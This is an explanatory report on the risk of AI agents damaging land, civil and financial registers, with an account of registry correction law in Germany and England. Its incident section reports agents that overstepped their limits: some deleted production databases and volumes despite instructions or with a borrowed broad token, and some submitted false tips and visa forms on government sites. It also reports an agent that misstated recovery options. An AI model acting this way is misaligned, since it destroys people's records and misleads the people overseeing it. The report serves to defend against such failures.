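# Guarding land registers, civil records and financial ledgers against destructive actions by AI agents

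## What an authoritative registry is and how an AI agent can damage it

An authoritative registry is a record that the law, or the parties to an arrangement, treat as settling a fact. A land register determines who owns a plot and which lenders have a claim on it. A civil register determines whether two people are married or whether someone has died, and a bank's ledger determines what an account holds. Nearly all of these records are now in databases, and the people who keep them have begun to pass parts of the work to AI software built on language models. If that software wrongly deletes an entry, someone can lose a house or a pension.

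An ordinary database describes something that exists apart from it. If a warehouse's stock list shows forty chairs but the shelf holds thirty-eight, someone can count the chairs and correct the list. An authoritative registry often has nothing outside it to check against. In England and Wales, for example, the buyer of a registered house becomes its legal owner only when HM Land Registry, the government body that keeps the register, enters the buyer's name. Other people then rely on that entry when a bank lends against the house or, years later, the heirs divide it or sell it on. Each of those steps creates a new right that depends on the first entry, so a mistake in that entry can affect the later rights too. *Strategy 2025+* (HM Land Registry, 2025) reports that HM Land Registry guarantees more than 27 million titles, worth nearly £9 trillion, and that lenders have secured about £1.66 trillion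 against them.

### Agents, credentials and databases

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to other software, with little or no human direction between steps. An operator gives the model a task, such as "process this morning's mortgage discharges", and a list of tools it may use. The model writes a command as text, and a surrounding program passes it to the tool and returns the result as text. The model then uses the result to work out the next command. This loop can run hundreds of times before a person looks at it.

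Every command comes with a credential (a password, token or key) that identifies who is acting and what they may do. The receiving system checks the credential but cannot check whether the command is a good idea, so a command based on a misread instruction goes through just as a correct one would, as long as its credential is valid.

Write access is the technical ability to add, change or delete entries, or to change or delete the systems that store them. A destructive action removes, overwrites or falsifies an entry, or removes the means of restoring it. The definition covers more than deletion because some of the worst changes to a register delete nothing.

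A database transaction is a set of changes that the database applies together or not at all. In a house sale, it would remove the seller's name and enter the buyer's. Until the database makes the transaction permanent, or commits it, one command can cancel all the changes. After that, someone has to enter a new change to correct the data or restore a backup, which is a copy of the data from one moment, kept apart from the live system. If an agent destroys records at noon, restoring the previous midnight's backup brings them back but also erases every correct change that staff made that morning, unless the registry has a log of those changes and can replay them.

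### An example register

A hypothetical land register can illustrate these points with numbers. It holds 400,000 titles, each of which records one property and its owner. Over an eight-hour day, an AI agent makes 2,000 changes to the register and staff make 400. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

The agent makes 250 changes an hour and accounts for five-sixths of the day's total. If it starts misreading a form at ten o'clock and someone notices at noon, the register will contain 500 suspect changes mixed in with about 100 good ones by staff. The example register is busy for its size. Its 2,400 daily changes equal 0.6% of its titles, whereas HM Land Registry receives about 17,000 change requests a day, equal to about 0.06% of its titles.

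### Three levels of write access

What an agent can destroy depends less on how clever it is than on where its credential lets it in.

The first level is the registry's own application, the program with forms and buttons that staff use. Here the agent can make only the changes the forms allow, usually to one title at a time, and the program checks each change. The agent can still close a title, remove an owner's name or register a mortgage that does not exist, and it can repeat the mistake many times. HM Land Registry's *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) describes its new digital checks as a way to catch simple errors before a customer submits an application. Such a check can find an empty field, but it is unlikely to catch a wrong name entered in the right field.

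An agent at this level doesn't have to belong to the registry, because companies and law firms can use agents to prepare and send their filings. Docusign (2026), which sells electronic-signature software, advises US state registries to accept AI-assisted filings while leaving full legal liability with the human filer. It also recommends a tamper-evident log of the agent's inputs for high-risk filings. The advice mainly covers liability for false filings and how to trace them, and deals much less with preventing them.

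At the second level, the agent sends statements directly to the database, usually in SQL, the standard database language. A statement such as `UPDATE titles SET lender = 'Bank B' WHERE lender = 'Bank A'` changes every title that meets the condition after WHERE. Without the condition, it changes every title in the table. This bypasses the application's forms and checks, but rules built into the database still apply, such as one that forbids two titles with the same number. With broad permissions, an agent can alter any entry, delete a whole table, or edit the table that records earlier changes.

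The third level is infrastructure: the machines and disks that hold the database, the storage that holds its backups, the logs, and the keys that decrypt all of it. Commands at this level can delete a disk, shorten how long the system keeps backups, or destroy a key. They do not mention titles or owners, so rules about land do not block them. An agent tidying up unused storage could therefore delete the entire register. The next section recounts a real deletion of this kind at the software company PocketOS. The loss would be worst for a register with no paper copy. In the parts of Greece that have the modern land register, the law requires staff to keep and update its data only electronically, in a central national database, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Land registers in EU countries*. If such a database and its backups were both lost, staff could perhaps rebuild much of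 it from deeds in lawyers' files, but this would take a long time, and nobody could sell a house with confidence until it was done.

### Five kinds of damage

Erasure is the simplest kind of damage. Someone asks the agent in the example register to remove duplicate titles. It finds two entries for Flat 4, Mill House, and deletes one, but the entries were for flats in two different buildings called Mill House. The owner whose entry was deleted now has no title, though a search will at least reveal the gap.

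When an agent overwrites an entry, it leaves no gap to show that information has been lost. Suppose two banks merge, and an agent updates the lender's name on a mortgage by replacing the whole entry with a new version. The new version carries today's date instead of the date of the original loan, which can decide which lender gets paid first if the owner defaults. The entry still looks complete, and without a history of earlier versions, nobody has any reason to doubt it.

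A false entry in valid form is even harder to detect. An agent might read a deed with an unusual layout and register the witness as the buyer. The title number exists, the name belongs to a real person, every field is filled in, and the application accepts the change. Land registrars already worry about this. *AI Working Group* (2026), a presentation by the European Land Registry Association (ELRA), lists among AI's limitations being misled by a document's structure or layout, and hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements that look right. The association also asks whether a tool introduced to prevent typing errors might cause misreadings instead.

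A mass change applies a single error to many records. For example, an agent working directly in the database tries to correct the postcode of one street, omits the condition that limits the change to that street, and gives all 400,000 titles the same postcode in a few seconds. At its ordinary pace, the agent would need 200 working days to change that many. This may be one of the easier kinds of damage to catch because it is so visible. A registrar would worry more about slower damage, such as an agent applying one misunderstanding to every tenth application for a month.

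The last kind of damage is the loss of backups or evidence. An agent that runs short of disk space might delete older backups and the log of who changed what. This harms owners later, when a wrong entry is discovered. Staff then have no earlier copy to restore, and a person who says the house was theirs has lost the best proof of it.

### Putting back the data and putting back the right

Engineers and lawyers mean different things by reversing a change. A change is technically reversible if someone can restore the data, and legally reversible if the person who lost the house, the mortgage or the money can regain the right to that same thing.

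Restoring a register entry does not always restore the owner's rights. For example, an agent wrongly transfers a house from Anna to Ben in the register on Monday. On Wednesday Ben sells it to Carla, who has checked the register and borrows from a bank to pay. On Thursday the registry discovers the error. Staff can restore Anna's entry from the backup in seconds, but Anna may still not get the house back, because Carla and her bank relied on the register and many legal systems protect people who do so. German law, for example, generally protects a buyer who relied in good faith on a wrong entry. Anna may get compensation instead. If staff restore the old entry without asking a lawyer, they may make a second wrongful change, this time against Carla.

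An owner's right can also survive when the record is permanently lost. Suppose the agent erases a title, no backup survives, and nobody has dealt with the property since. The owner may still be able to prove the purchase from the original deed and have a registrar or court order a new entry.

The civil and financial cases follow the same pattern. A clerk can cancel a false death entry in a minute, but by then the heirs may have sold the person's furniture. If an agent credits an account with money that its holder does not own, the bank can post a correction the next morning, but the holder may have withdrawn the money overnight. In all of these cases, technical reversibility depends on copies and logs, which the registry controls, while legal reversibility depends on what other people have done in the meantime and tends to decline with time. A quick but imperfect repair can therefore protect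 a right that would be lost if the registry took a week to make a perfect one.

### How far registries have automated

This matters for the plans in England and Wales, which are largely about speed. HM Land Registry already makes about 1 million updates to the register almost instantly each year. That is a little under a quarter of all requests, if its figure of 17,000 requests a day refers to working days. According to its strategy, by 2030 it will have automated "many simple requests to change the register", including remortgages and straightforward sales of registered property. By 2035 it expects to have automated almost all simple requests and to offer near-instant service to people buying and selling homes. It also expects to be automating more complex cases by then, alongside experts who check quality and make decisions. The law firm Linklaters expects a gradual rollout, with some applications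 going through quickly and others waiting in the traditional queue for several years.

The main obstacle to automation is that much of the register is text without the structure that software needs. HM Land Registry acknowledges that this prevents it from automating more or taking full advantage of AI. The delays frustrate people in the property market, but they also leave time for someone to spot a mistake before a buyer or lender relies on it. A near-instant service removes most of that time.

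HM Land Registry already removes deceased owners' names from the register without a caseworker. In one financial year, it also automated 30,000 applications to add a further mortgage or similar charge. It describes this work as automation and does not mention AI. Removing a name is still destructive if the death record belongs to someone else.

Language models are already used in registry work to migrate old records. Local land charges are restrictions such as tree preservation orders, and HM Land Registry is moving the records of them from local councils into one national register. *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (HM Land Registry, 2026) describes a tool that combines text recognition with a large language model to extract data from old council records. For the London borough of Newham, staff had estimated that the work would take 20 people three months. With the tool,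 it took four people four weeks, roughly a fifteenth of the labour. One person runs the tool and a separate quality team cross-checks the output. Every batch passed first time, but HM Land Registry doesn't say how many entries the team compares with the originals, so it is hard to judge how much a pass means. Mistakes at this stage are relatively easy to catch and correct, because people check the data before it goes into the national register and the councils presumably still have their own records.

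As of early December 2026, no land, civil or company registry is publicly known to let an AI agent write entries freely. It is less clear whether private banks and firms do, because they do not have to disclose what software posts to their ledgers.

The nearest case is in Dubai, whose land department runs a platform for property developers. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Land Department launches initial registration to boost real estate efficiency*, AI reads passports and sales contracts and fills in the fields, and a registration that complies with the business rules is "eligible for approval upon submission". If no official checks the form after that, a misreading by the AI could end up in the register unnoticed. The announcement doesn't specify whether an official does. At a trade show, the department said only that the AI supports the processing of transactions that meet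 the criteria, according to Gulf News' *A panel discussion explored the evolution of AI* (2026). In both accounts, the AI fills in forms under fixed rules, whereas an agent would choose its own commands.

The OECD's *Law 5142/2024 Completion of land registration, simplification of procedures* (2025) describes a Greek AI tool that reads property contracts, checks that they are complete and recommends approval or rejection, leaving the final decision to a supervisor. In *Land registry*, a report by the Greek state news agency AMNA, the responsible minister said that "AI will not make decisions". That is somewhat hard to reconcile with the government's claim that a check now costing 15 euros could cost as little as 30 cents, which would pay for perhaps a minute or two of a supervisor's time. Tests so far show a smaller gain, with processing time down to less than half or even a third. The trade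 site ered.gr reports that the registry completed 650,000 cases in 2025, more than double the year before, and partly credits the AI review.

Plain automation has gone further in registries than AI has. In the Russian republic of Tatarstan, a software robot, which repeats a fixed procedure, had processed 77% of the documents in the register of municipal legal acts by the end of 2025, according to the Tatarstan Ministry of Justice's *In Tatarstan, 77% of municipal legal acts are automatically entered* (2026). The OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026) describes a Ukrainian AI agent that issues documents such as income certificates on request, which requires reading records but not changing them. A draft decree of 25 November 2026 from Ukraine's regional development ministry, Мінрегіон's *Про реалізацію експериментального проекту щодо проведення державної реєстрації права власності*, would go further with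 a pilot that registers the ownership of newly finished private houses "in automatic mode". Such a system could run on fixed rules without a language model.

ELRA's working group has preliminarily concluded that AI should support registrars and not replace them, and it plans a first draft of its guidelines for 2027. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) describes the legal frameworks for fully autonomous agents in government as "still evolving", while governments are already building the systems on which such agents would run.

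## What happened when AI agents deleted or altered live records

The best-documented deletions by AI agents took place at three small software businesses in 2025 and 2026. Their databases held business contacts, students' homework and car-rental bookings, so no one's home was at risk. But the agents could delete whole databases, and in one case the underlying disk, and that kind of write access would do the most harm in a registry. Each agent had an instruction that would have prevented the loss if the agent had followed it.

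### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who build software businesses, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software on request. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that he had spent nine days directing the agent to build a front end, the screens that users see, for a database of business contacts. The app and its database both ran inside Replit. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, but the agent deleted the entire database.

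The agent working on the app could send commands to the database of live contacts because Replit did not yet automatically separate development, where programmers try things out, from production, the live system that people use. The freeze existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and no database setting enforced it.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery instead, and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. In either case, Lemkin could easily have given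 up if he had believed the agent, so registry staff in the same position should get recovery advice from a source other than the agent.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and built a planning mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

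Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. Its course platform was hosted on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was moving another website to AWS with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, gives a timeline of that night and the following day.

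The agent was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of everything it has built, and the command `terraform destroy` removes whatever is on the list. Grigorev had put the new website into the same Terraform setup as the live course platform, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had also just changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build it again. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but some duplicates already existed. He told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those.

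While the agent worked on the duplicates, Grigorev fetched the Terraform state file from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the old file over the current one without Grigorev noticing, so Terraform's state file now described the live course platform. When the agent could not finish deleting the duplicates one at a time, it said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this seemed logical and let it go ahead.

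The command removed the database, the servers and the network around them. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard scores. The command also removed the automated snapshots, AWS's backups of the database, because the request to AWS was to delete everything.

Around midnight Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff replied about 40 minutes later that they could see a snapshot that did not appear in his console. They restored it roughly 24 hours after the deletion, and one of the recovered tables contained 1,943,200 rows.

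Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. Fortune (2026) traces the root cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Both accounts are fair, but the mistake would have done much less damage if the agent's credential had not allowed it to delete the live database. Grigorev did, in a sense, review the destructive command. He read the agent's explanation and found it reasonable, but the explanation left out that the list had changed.

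His agents no longer run Terraform commands. He reads each plan and runs any destructive command himself, and he keeps backups that Terraform does not manage.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. gu-log's blog post *9 Seconds to Wipe Production*, dated 25 April 2026, puts the deletion on a Friday afternoon, which would be 24 April. Some reports give the 25th, perhaps because the founder, Jer Crane, wrote his public account more than 30 hours later.

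PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was apparently working in staging, a test copy of the system, and nobody had asked it to delete a database. It found a token in a file on the user's computer and used it to send a single command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted a volume, a virtual disk that held the production database. The agent seems to have mistaken it for a staging disk.

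Crane's company had created the token for routine work on web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make it obvious which one to choose. The command went to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it instructions, and the API carried out deletions immediately, with no way to undo them. A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

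The AI agent deleted the production volume in nine seconds. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and that the latest copy he could recover was three months old. A rental business relying on that copy would have been missing three months of bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

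Railway recovered the database with all of its data. According to Abdelwahab, the command had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who have not set up any backups. He does not say which copy Railway restored, but Crane could not see either one from his account.

### Instructions, permissions and copies out of reach

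Lemkin's instruction was about as clear as an instruction can be, and it is hard to see what he could have added. Grigorev's was clear too, but to follow it the agent had to know which resources were duplicates, and by the end it was working from the wrong list. At PocketOS, the agent later quoted an emphatic rule against guessing, which appears to have been part of its instructions. Such a rule only helps if the model recognises that it is guessing. Better wording might have prevented the incident at PocketOS.

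Replit's database, AWS and Railway all accepted the agents' commands because the agents had permission to send them. If the systems had rejected the commands, the agents would have done no damage.

A warning may do little to stop an agent. Prisma, which makes database software, describes a case in which someone asked an agent to change one field and the agent deleted 87 tables. The configuration file pointed to the production database, and the tool did not check this. Prisma admits that when its software blocks a risky command, the error message names the option that overrides the block. A person might stop to think at that message, but an agent trying to finish its task is likely to add the option and run the command again.

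Reports of these incidents gave a lot of attention to the agents' confessions. Replit's agent wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment", and PocketOS's agent listed the checks it had skipped. These confessions are weak evidence about the cause. When asked to explain itself, a language model writes a plausible answer based on the conversation so far, and it may have no more information about what went wrong than the person asking. A log of the agent's commands is more useful, provided the agent could not edit it.

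AWS and Railway restored the data from copies that the customer's credentials could not access, so an agent using those credentials could not delete them. Replit is a less clear example, because its backups survived but there is no sign that the agent tried to delete them. Grigorev and Crane were lucky, because neither seems to have known beforehand that these copies existed. A registry would want to arrange such a copy in advance and know who can restore it.

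### Railway's 48-hour delay

Within the week, Railway changed its API so that a deletion made through it has the same 48-hour undo window as one made on the website. Railway now also delays the deletion of backups. During the window, the data stays in place but nobody can use the volume. Railway emails the administrators a link that cancels the deletion, as its support bot explains in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*.

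At least one Railway employee already knew about the gap. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through the same API command and asked for any surviving copy. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to the website. It isn't clear why Railway could recover PocketOS's data after giving that answer. Crane's post had attracted a lot of attention by then, which may have been a factor.

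The delay is an improvement, though a registry would probably want a longer one. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday, before a Monday-to-Friday office reopened. The delay also only helps if an administrator reads the email.

The window also doesn't help with changes inside a database. It opens only when a volume is deleted, so it doesn't open when an agent enters a false owner or overwrites a mortgage.

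### Unwanted submissions to government websites

An agent can sometimes enter information into an official system without a credential, because governments publish forms that anyone can fill in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, released on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases, it got around technical restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and says it has notified each agency and briefed the White House.

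The case that drew the most attention happened on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, was running an automated test that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for public tips. The model filled in the form as though it were a witness and wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description.

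Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote them may have been thinking of deletions. A false witness statement deletes nothing, but it could have sent detectives after the wrong person. A registry that bans "destructive" changes without defining them leaves the model to decide whether a false entry counts.

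The tip seems to have done no harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. But Anthropic did not find the tip in its test logs until 28 September, ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only on 7 October and called the delay "unacceptable". A house can be sold in ten weeks, so a similar delay in finding a false entry in a land register could affect a sale.

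Anthropic did not name the agencies, but *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said a model under test had submitted visa applications. All 20 applications were for nonimmigrant visas, with one submitted in May and the rest in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the department had not processed any when the problem came to light. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that the practice environments for the test had failed to load. The agents then submitted the forms on the real site.

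Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company says it is changing its training to make this rarer, and it has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The White House's AI task force, which President Trump had announced days earlier, told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately.

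A false visa application or police tip has little effect until an official acts on it. Many registry applications also still wait for a caseworker. Once a registry automates that step, as HM Land Registry plans to do for simple requests, an agent at a law firm could change the register with one mistaken submission that passes the automated checks.

In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune. That month the research organisation Transluce also published evidence of agents behaving aggressively on government websites. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used public web records to trace the activity to sites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. They had earlier attributed similar activity to OpenAI but do not confidently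 attribute the Canadian activity to it.

On 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, apparently to look up school statistics. The statistics match a question in a public test of web-search ability, so the agents were probably trying to answer it and had not been told to hack anything. Agents also sent Library and Archives Canada requests about divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The agents' crude attempts to hack both sites failed. Cable and colleagues found no case of agents obtaining information that was not already public, and the Department of Education saw no effect on its services.

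The Canadian requests come closest of these incidents to involving a civil register. The agents there were trying to read old records, but this simple search for facts seems to have led them to try to break into the systems that held the records. A registry that gives an agent read-only work should probably not assume that the agent will only read.

### How far the evidence goes

These are a few publicised cases, and they may not be representative. Nobody outside the companies knows how often agents have worked on live databases without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all wrote about their losses in public, but a bank that found a similar error in its ledger would have good reasons to fix it quietly. On the other hand, small firms in a hurry probably have weaker protections than a national land registry, so the danger to a registry may be smaller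 than these cases suggest.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides one of the few large counts of incidents. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models at work and found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system, so the low count is limited evidence of safety. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out only 9.2 million for closer review. Because the search was for unauthorised access, it also reveals little about how often an agent with valid permission deletes the wrong thing. Much of the material came from tests and training. The controlled database experiment described under "Limiting what the agent can write" does make it possible to compare failures with a known number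 of trials.

None of the incidents involved a land register, a civil register or a bank's ledger. Attacks and fires have hit state registers, as later sections describe, but no AI agent is publicly known to have erased one. A registry could still be at risk, depending on its own permissions, because Railway's API would have deleted the volume even if it had held land titles.

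## How land and civil registers correct an entry without erasing it

Long before registries had computers, clerks in many of them corrected a wrong entry by adding the correction and leaving the old entry readable. This method suits a registry that lets an AI agent write, because an agent's mistake stays in the record next to the entry it replaced. Its weakness is that people act on the current entry, so someone may buy a house because of a mistaken one before anyone has looked at the history.

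### The German deletion note

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Beschluss V ZB 17/22* (2023), a decision of Germany's highest civil court, explains how the German land register handles deletions. Each property has its own page, and nobody may erase anything on it or make it illegible. When a mortgage ends, the registry adds a deletion note, a new entry stating that the earlier one no longer has effect. It also underlines or crosses out the old entry in red, though the marks may appear in black on a computerised page. Anyone permitted to inspect the page can still read the old entry.

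Under Bavaria's instructions to its land registries, the *GBGA*, a clerk who finds a mistaken red mark must take it to a judicial officer or an authorised registrar, who decides what to do. The registry can correct even this kind of error by adding a note to the page stating that the red mark was a mistake.

Austria also bans erasure. Under jusline.at's *§ 104 GBG 1955* (1955), a clerk who notices an error while still making an entry corrects it without a court order. Completing the entry is similar to committing a database transaction. After that, only the land register court can order a correction, and it must hear the people concerned if the error could have legal consequences.

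A database can follow the German rule if it is append-only, meaning that software can add entries but cannot change or remove them. In such a register, the agent that mistook the two flats at Mill House for duplicates could at most have added a deletion note to one of them. The owner's entry would remain with its original date, and staff could cancel the deletion note with another note. The agent that replaced a mortgage entry when two banks merged could only have added a new version beside the old one, so the date of the original loan would survive.

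### An owner who wanted a clean page

A permanent record can harm the people named in it. The 2023 decision concerned the owner of three flats in Berlin. Between 2003 and 2014, the registry had entered a forced sale, insolvency proceedings and two mortgages for unpaid debts on each flat's page. By 2021 it had deleted them all, but the entries remained readable under their red marks. The owner argued that this was damaging their credit and asked for new pages without the entries.

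The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, refused to have deleted entries permanently removed from the land register. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, except where an authority needs the data for a task in the public interest. The court held that this exception covers the land register, because permanently removing old entries would make it less reliable. Deleted entries must therefore stay readable indefinitely, even when the debts behind them no longer exist. German courts delete a person's entry in the register of debtors after three years, but the court saw no unfairness in this difference. The register of debtors is for judging someone's credit, whereas the land register must record all past and present rights in a property.

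The court also reasoned that if everyone with a deleted entry of this kind could demand a new page, the extra work would seriously disrupt the registries. For a flat, staff would also have to record the change on the pages of the other flats in the building.

As an exception, a registry rewrites a page that has become hard to follow, and it may rewrite one that it could make much simpler. The court had previously required a new page for an owner who had changed their first name under the law on transsexual people then in force, because that law prohibited disclosing the old name. Another German court required the same when an entry revealed an adoption. Many judges and legal scholars would also allow a new page when the registry made the entry unlawfully and harmed the owner's legitimate interests. The court did not have to decide this, because the entries for the Berlin flats were lawful.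 An owner whose page showed a debt that an AI agent had invented might have a stronger case for a new page.

When the registry opens a new page, it closes the old one but keeps it, and the new page has to refer to the old one. The court expected lenders to follow the reference and ask to see the old page, so the owner would have gained little from a new one.

German law protects privacy mainly by limiting who can read the register. A reader must show a legitimate interest, and the registry can restrict that reader to part of a page or to the current page. A registry using an AI agent could likewise respond to privacy requests by closing old entries to most readers, so the agent would not need a command that erases them.

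### When a buyer relies on a wrong entry

Under the German rule of good-faith reliance, the law treats the register as correct in favour of anyone who acquires land through a transaction, unless the register contains an objection to the entry or the person knows that the entry is wrong. A deletion is also an entry, so buyers can rely on a wrong deletion.

If an agent deletes a bank's mortgage from the land register by mistake, the next buyer sees the entry struck through with a deletion note, just as it would appear if the seller had repaid the loan. Only actual knowledge of the mistake counts against the buyer, and the struck-through entry doesn't reveal the mistake. The buyer therefore takes the house free of the mortgage, and the bank loses its mortgage even though the old entry is still readable.

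The Bundesgerichtshof's *Beschluss V ZB 8/25* (2025) concerned a property that two people owned in equal halves. One of them died in 2018, and the registry should have entered her heir as the owner of her half. It mistakenly entered him as the owner of the whole property, and in January 2019 he gave all of it to his grandson. The other half-owner later died, and his widow asked the registry to enter an objection.

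The court ruled that the grandson could rely on the register, even though the property was a gift within the family. If he didn't know about the mistake, he became the owner of the whole property. The register would then be correct again, and it would be too late for an objection. The widow would have lost her half, but she would have a claim against him because he had paid nothing for it.

There were signs that he did know. According to the widow, he had said several times that he owned only half, and until 2023 he had asked to be repaid only half of the property's costs. The court sent the case back because the lower court had not weighed these signs together. Almost seven years after the gift, it was still unclear who owned the widow's half. An agent that reads "one half" as "the whole" would cause the same problem, and the old entry for the other half-owner would not prevent it.

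### The official objection

German registries use an official objection, a warning they enter against an entry that may be wrong. It prevents anyone from acquiring the property, or a right in it, by relying on the disputed entry while the people concerned argue their case, but it doesn't restore the lost right. The registry must enter an objection on its own initiative if it broke a legal rule in making an entry and the register became incorrect as a result.

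One such dispute was about a flat in Meißen. In 2016, the registry entered a man as its owner and recorded a right of pre-emption for his wife, which allowed her to step in and buy the flat if he sold it. They later divorced, and in 2019 he agreed to sell it to outside buyers. His ex-wife and the tenant, who claimed a similar right under tenancy law, both tried to step in. The man transferred the flat to the tenant. In March 2022, the registry deleted the ex-wife's right without giving her a chance to respond.

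The registry had relied on a notary's deed and a court judgment that was not yet final. In *Beschluss V ZB 58/22* (2023), the Bundesgerichtshof held that these were not enough. The deed proved that the seller, the outside buyers and the tenant had agreed that the tenant had validly used his right, but the ex-wife had not agreed to anything. An AI agent could easily make the same mistake, since the deed stated that the tenant's right was valid.

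The court required much stronger proof for deleting a right than for entering an objection to the deletion. A registry can delete a right without its holder's consent only if official or officially certified documents rule out all but the remotest possibility that the right still exists. To have an objection entered, the ex-wife only had to show that the deletion was probably wrong. The court found that it was, because a right of pre-emption that an owner grants to a family member takes priority over the tenant's, even after a divorce. It ordered the registry to enter the objection.

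By then, almost 13 months had passed since the deletion. If the tenant had sold the flat in that time to someone who didn't know about the mistake, the ex-wife might have lost her right for good. Courts can move faster by ordering an objection without first hearing the person currently registered, if a hearing could cause the real holder to lose the right.

The objection also works against false additions. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Beschluss V ZB 28/25* (2025) upheld one against a mortgage of €31,704.90 on a convicted murderer's share of a property. The federal prosecutor had requested the mortgage to secure the costs of the trial but had no authority to collect those costs separately from a fine or similar penalty. When a public authority requests an entry, the registry is supposed to check the form of the request and whether that authority may make requests of that kind, which it failed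 to do in this case. Even when the registry makes this limited check, it has the same weakness as checking a credential, because it generally doesn't cover whether the debt exists.

### Alteration and rectification in England and Wales

The current register in England and Wales shows less history than the German one. The registrar can replace the register of a title with a new edition that contains only the entries still in force. If an agent prepared the new edition and left out a mortgage, nothing in that edition would show that the mortgage was missing. Software could catch the omission by comparing the two editions before the new one takes effect.

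Schedule 4 of the *Land Registration Act 2002* lets a court or the registrar alter the register to correct a mistake, to bring it up to date, or to give effect to a right that registration did not override. The registrar, but not the court, can also remove a superfluous entry. According to the Act's official notes, this power was expected to become important with electronic conveyancing, the online transfer of property, because lawyers would no longer have to deal with outdated entries. A registry might be tempted to give this work to an AI agent, which would have to confirm that nobody still held the right an entry recorded before removing it.

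An alteration is called rectification if it corrects a mistake and harms a registered owner's title. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 39* gives the example of a house registered with a large garden, most of which an earlier owner had already sold as a building plot. Removing the plot from the title would probably be rectification, because the registered owner would lose land. If the buyer of the plot already occupied it, removing it would be an ordinary alteration.

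The court or registrar cannot rectify the register against an owner in possession of the land without that owner's consent, unless the owner caused or substantially contributed to the mistake through fraud or lack of proper care, or it would be unjust to leave the mistake in place. If this rule does not prevent a correction, the court or registrar must make it unless there are exceptional circumstances.

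In the earlier example, an agent wrongly transferred Anna's house to Ben, and Ben sold it to Carla. In England, a lot could depend on whether Carla had moved in. If she had, Anna would have to show that Carla was at fault or that it would be unjust not to correct the register. If the house was still empty, Anna would probably have a better chance. In Germany, the outcome would depend more on what Carla knew when she applied to become the registered owner. In either country, the person who loses the house may get compensation.

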